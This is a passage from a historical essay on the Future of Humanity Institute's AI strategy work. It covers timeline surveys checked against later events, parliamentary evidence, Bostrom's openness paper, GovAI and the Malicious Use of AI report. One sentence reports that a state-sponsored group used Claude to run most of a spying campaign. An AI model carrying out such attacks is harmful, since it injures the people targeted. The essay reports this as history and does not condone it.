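| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | – | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The main forecast barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two answered much as the others did. Opinion on safety shifted earlier and more steadily. The share who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from 49% in 2016, by the later paper's count, to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

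Grace ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts had posted no results on its blog by May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a mid-2026 forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and proven forecasters. The panel's median date was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, although the target looks easier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteers, many of them early in AI careers, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence, as Grace defined it, by 2030.

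Some specialists now put the danger far above the survey's 5%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, who gave more than a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50%. These are estimates from individuals who spoke out, so they aren't directly comparable with a survey median. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic.

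### The forecasts against events

The survey's 32 forecasts for single tasks are a better test of accuracy than its 50% forecast for 2061, because one event can't show whether a 50% forecast was right. Many of the dates forecast for those tasks have passed.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
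| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do this by then |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | AI reached gold-medal standard at a comparable contest in 2025 |
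| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | AI proved such theorems in 2026 |

The respondents did quite well on games, but they were too optimistic about laundry and decades too pessimistic about mathematics. The nearest evidence on the Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates, comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 there. Research results from the following year leave little doubt that AI could also do well on the Putnam.

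On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Under the 2016 question, the AI had to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with them. OpenAI's model worked mostly from a single prompt per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it meets the autonomy requirement fairly well. But people supplied the problems, so the release does not show a model choosing its own theorems. The proving, which most mathematicians would probably call the harder part, came 33 years earlier than forecast.

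Respondents in 2023 made the same error. Grace and colleagues found that they still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Of the 18 original tasks compared, 15 had later predicted dates than in 2016. Slow progress can't be the whole explanation, because respondents predicted that AI would learn to write even simple sorting programs at some future date, when ChatGPT could already write them. Some may have read the tasks very strictly, or assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI could already do.

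Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though the general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had done worse.

The survey's largest error may turn out to be its forecast for the respondents' own job. In 2016, they gave even odds that the work of an AI researcher would be automated within 80 to 124 years, depending on the region. Ten years later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025,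 and 20 of them named such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to outperform the best human research teams during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. This is also a forecast, but unlike most of Grace's respondents, they forecast AI for a living. Even if this happens twenty years later than they expect, the survey's date will have been much too late.

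## From an AI strategy team to the Governance of AI Program

Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, who co-wrote the survey, also worked with FHI's AI strategy group, which started small. In the summer of 2016, FHI hired Miles Brundage as a policy research fellow at the AI strategy centre it ran with Cambridge. Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager, set up a Global Politics of AI Research Group. FHI reported that the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year.

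### Evidence to two parliaments

On 24 May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI appeared before a House of Commons committee examining robotics and AI. When the chair asked how close general-purpose intelligent machines were, Cotton-Barratt cited expert surveys that put the even-odds date in the same range Müller and Bostrom had reported. He added that there might be a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2020s.

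In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), he advised MPs to leave the long-term questions open for now and check that rules written for current systems would still work if those systems became far more capable, because such arrangements are hard to change later. He also wanted more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. He said such work would be too early for most technologies, since research gets easier once there is something to study, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so large.

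The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, cites Cotton-Barratt's evidence on transparency, privacy in healthcare and who should help to design the rules. The committee used his phrase when it concluded that the UK was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI. It also credited him with saying that nobody really knew how DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human player of the board game Go, although he had told the members he was repeating an earlier witness. The report describes FHI's work on safe interruption as a "kill switch" developed by DeepMind and Oxford academics, whom it does not name.

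The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute. FHI and three partner organisations had proposed something similar, modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The campaign group Future Advocacy had made the same proposal, the innovation charity Nesta had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission", and another witness had praised the Warnock model at the same hearing. FHI contributed to the recommendation, but the committee might well have made it without FHI.

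FHI's annual review was at best premature in saying that in January 2017 the government "announced its intention to create this standing commission". The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page dates the government's response to 16 January. Three days later, the British Academy (2017) welcomed a vaguer "signal" that the government would draw on expertise. The government later set up an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but no commission of the kind the committee had described.

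In the same months, Niel Bowerman of FHI spoke to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee about the ethics of AI. The committee's January 2017 report, which FHI did not claim to have influenced, called for new rules on liability, including compulsory insurance for self-driving cars.

### Openness and superintelligence policy

Bostrom finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in April 2016, a few months after OpenAI's founders said they would share their research widely. The paper appeared in a journal in early 2017. He asked whether such sharing is good for the world, and considered openness about source code, scientific findings, data, capabilities, goals and safety techniques separately.

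In the short term he expected openness to do mostly good, because publishing an idea lets more people use it. His main worry was a race between developers close to the arrival of very advanced AI. In a made-up example, the leading developer is twelve months ahead and needs six months of extra work to make its system safe, so it can do that work and still finish first. If it had published its code and methods, its lead might be only two months, and it would lose the race if it took the same precautions. Its rivals would face the same pressure to skip safety work.

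This argument doesn't apply to every kind of openness. Sharing safety techniques makes precautions easier for everyone to take, and openness about goals can build trust, so Bostrom favoured both. Openness can also prevent a small group from keeping the benefits or power of AI for itself. Whether more openness is desirable depends partly on whose interests count. People alive now might gain a great deal from faster progress, because they could die before the benefits arrive if it is slower. For future generations, a delay of some years matters far less than whether the transition goes safely.

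The case for secrecy also depends on how the leading developer uses its lead. A developer that sees little danger may spend the extra months making its system more powerful, and secrecy will make its mistakes harder for outsiders to notice. In its first update of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute called the paper the "first thorough investigation" of openness with existential risk in mind. Brundage was building a mathematical model of the problem at the time, but the institute reported no results from it in later updates.

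*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, December 2016) examines which considerations policymakers should weigh more heavily than usual if machines far more intelligent than people may be coming. A version published in 2020 groups these considerations under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under allocation, for example, it argues that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence because everyone would bear some of the risk. Population covers digital minds, which might deserve moral consideration and which their owners could copy very quickly. The paper suggests directions for policy but leaves open which laws or institutions would carry them out.

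### Dafoe's team

Dafoe took a year's sabbatical from Yale in 2017 to work at FHI, where he and Flynn organised the strategy team. FHI described the members' work in its autumn update. Ben Garfinkel studied historical cases and international governance. Jade Leung, a new doctoral student in international relations, was reviewing research on how countries govern emerging technologies. Zhang, who was visiting another Oxford college, ran surveys of public attitudes to AI, and an intern, Tamay Besiroglu, modelled AI races with game theory.

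FHI also joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded to work out good practices for AI development. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017) reported on 18 May that FHI would contribute to the partnership's work on safety-critical AI. FHI did not mention joining in its update for that quarter.

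Dafoe and Brundage wrote FHI's submission to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom also appeared in person, and the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists him and two computer scientists as the witnesses for the first eight questions. According to *Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, he did not go into the existential risks there, while the written submission explicitly addressed long-term safety.

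The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), cited FHI's submission on a more immediate danger, spear phishing. In spear phishing, an attacker writes an email to fool one particular person, usually to steal data or install harmful software. Such emails take a lot of work, and FHI had warned that AI could write them in bulk.

In the winter update, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that the strategy work would continue as the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), co-directed by Bostrom and Dafoe. The programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus on advanced future systems.

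### Advice that outsiders cannot check

Readers can compare what FHI said with what the committees wrote for the two British inquiries. A third British event is independently confirmed, though it has no documented effect. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a page from the APPG for Future Generations, a cross-party group of UK parliamentarians, lists Bostrom among those at the group's meeting of 19 July 2017 on how to make AI safe.

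Much of the rest is harder to assess. In its review of 2016, FHI reported consultations with the UK prime minister's office, the US Department of Defense and two American research agencies for intelligence and defence, but gave no dates, subjects or outcomes. FHI said that Bostrom presented to the chief executives of "leading Chinese technology firms" in the second quarter of 2017, but did not name the firms. The autumn list of Dafoe's activities ends with "consulting" and gives no further detail.

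This continued under GovAI, which in early 2019 called itself the Center for the Governance of AI and wrote that it "actively advises governments and industry leaders". The bodies it named, including the European Commission and the US Congress, had been involved in events where its researchers spoke. These talks are easy to verify, but they are much weaker evidence of influence than a citation in a committee's report.

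### The research agenda

The autumn 2017 update mentioned an AI strategy research agenda by Dafoe that was "not yet public". He presented its outline that December at a machine learning conference. Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, defined the governance problem as that of devising global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure advanced AI is developed and used beneficially. He divided the research into three parts:

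- The technical landscape covers what AI will be able to do, how fast it will progress and how hard it will be to make safe.
- AI politics covers the interests and conflicts of the people involved, from public opinion and unemployment to trade, military competition and AI races.
- AI governance covers the values that a global system should serve and the institutions that could put them into practice.

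He published the full agenda in August 2018 and called the third part "ideal governance".

The parts depend on one another, as Dafoe showed with the "safety production function", the relation between spending on safety and the safety that results. Making an advanced system safe might add 10% to the cost of development, or 1,000%. A careful company could still compete at 10%, but at 1,000% it would pay eleven times as much as a careless rival and would probably need a binding agreement with that rival to stay competitive.

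Safety work may cause little delay if engineers can do it alongside development, but if they can do it only once the system exists, the leader has to give up some of its lead, which is the situation Bostrom feared. One view on Dafoe's slides was that safety would not be hard with two years to work on the finished system, but would be almost impossible without them. Dafoe did not claim to know which view was right. He argued that uncertainty is no reason to dismiss the subject, and that studying a risk does not imply believing it is probable.

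### The report on malicious use

FHI's best-known governance publication, a report on the misuse of AI, dealt with nearer-term dangers. It grew out of a workshop that FHI hosted on 19 and 20 February 2017, chaired by Brundage and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. More than thirty people took part, with expertise ranging from cybersecurity to counter-terrorism. A year of further work led to the 100-page report, which had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins 2018).

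In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, if only as a research demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They also expected it to make new attacks possible, including attacks on the AI systems that defenders use, and to make typical attacks more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

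Spear phishing shows how the first change works. A criminal can send one crude email to a million people or spend hours researching a single victim. Software that does the research and the writing removes that choice between scale and quality. The report applies the same reasoning to three areas:

| Area | Existing threats that AI could expand | New threats |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Spear phishing and other labour-intensive attacks | Impersonation with synthetic speech, automated hacking, corrupted training data |
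| Physical | Attacks with drones and autonomous weapons | Making self-driving cars crash, swarms of thousands of tiny drones |
| Political | Mass surveillance, targeted propaganda, manipulated video | Manipulation based on analysis of people's moods and beliefs |

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should consider possible misuse when they choose and publish their work, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. The discussion should include a wider range of people.

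"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested further study of two ideas, assessing the risks of some research before publication and letting people use a powerful system through a central provider without receiving a copy. Both ideas limit openness because an attacker can read a published paper as easily as anyone else, which is a simpler reason than Bostrom's.

Brundage and colleagues did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. They also excluded races in which competitors neglect safety without malicious intent, though they called such threats urgent. Policymakers could therefore take the report seriously without accepting any claim about superintelligence, but it did little to advance the central questions of Dafoe's agenda.

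GovAI's web page for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions coverage by hundreds of news outlets and praise from a British minister and an Australian general. OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse is a better sign of the report's relevance. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had co-written the report, but that alone doesn't show that it caused the decision. In April 2018, the Lords committee recommended that research funders require applicants to consider misuse, which closely resembles the report's second recommendation. But the committee's discussion drew on a visit to researchers in Cambridge, so the resemblance is weak evidence of FHI's influence.

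Some of the forecasts came true within the five years. Criminals were using synthetic voices for fraud by 2019. Largely automated hacking took longer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign.

### China and American public opinion

In March 2018 FHI published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which compared China's AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans. Ding also built an index of national AI capability, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. Such an index depends heavily on the measures it includes, but the result cast doubt on the common claim that China had already caught up.

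Zhang and Dafoe then had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 US adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, with answers weighted to represent the adult population. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The Center for the Governance of AI published the findings in January 2019.

After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it. Support was much higher among people with programming or computer science experience (58%) than among those without (31%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%). Most respondents (82%) said that robots or AI should be carefully managed.

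Respondents also rated thirteen problems by importance and by how likely they were to affect people within ten years. Surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest. Respondents most trusted university researchers and the US military to develop and manage AI, with about half expressing confidence in each, and they trusted Facebook least. Three months before the survey, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, which probably affected several of these answers.

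The researchers also tested whether arguments changed people's minds about military AI and cooperation with China. Information about the risks of an arms race slightly lowered support for more military investment. Neither a nationalist message nor a message about AI's threat to humanity had a detectable effect.

The median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. In the survey of AI researchers, the chance didn't reach 50% until over thirty years later. Part of the gap comes from the public survey's easier definition, which only required machines to beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. More Americans expected harm (34%, including 12% who chose "extremely bad") than benefit (26%). The authors called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive", which is fair for a first survey in which most people were judging technology they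 had never used.

### Independence and later careers

GovAI's 2019 annual report listed 7 core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators. The 2016 research group was larger, but most of its members were volunteers. In 2021, a year into the hiring freeze that eventually closed FHI, GovAI left Oxford and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

By then several of its researchers had moved to AI companies or were about to. Those companies could offer them direct influence over advanced systems, though also a financial stake in the firms whose conduct they had studied. The careers of the main people named in the updates went in several directions:

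| Person | Work in the updates | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director of FHI, co-director of GovAI | Founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative after FHI closed |
| Allan Dafoe | Co-director of GovAI | Joined DeepMind in 2021 to work on AI governance |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research, misuse report | OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, then founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies |
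| Jade Leung | International governance | OpenAI, then chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and adviser on AI to the prime minister |
| Ben Garfinkel | International governance | Director of the independent GovAI |
| Baobao Zhang | Public opinion | Political scientist at Syracuse University |
| Carrick Flynn | Organised the strategy team | Ran unsuccessfully for the US Congress in 2022 |
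| Owain Evans | Human intervention, survey of AI researchers | Founded Truthful AI, a safety research group in Berkeley |
| Stuart Armstrong | Safe interruption | Co-founded the company Aligned AI |
| Jan Leike | Reinforcement learning theory | DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic from 2024 |
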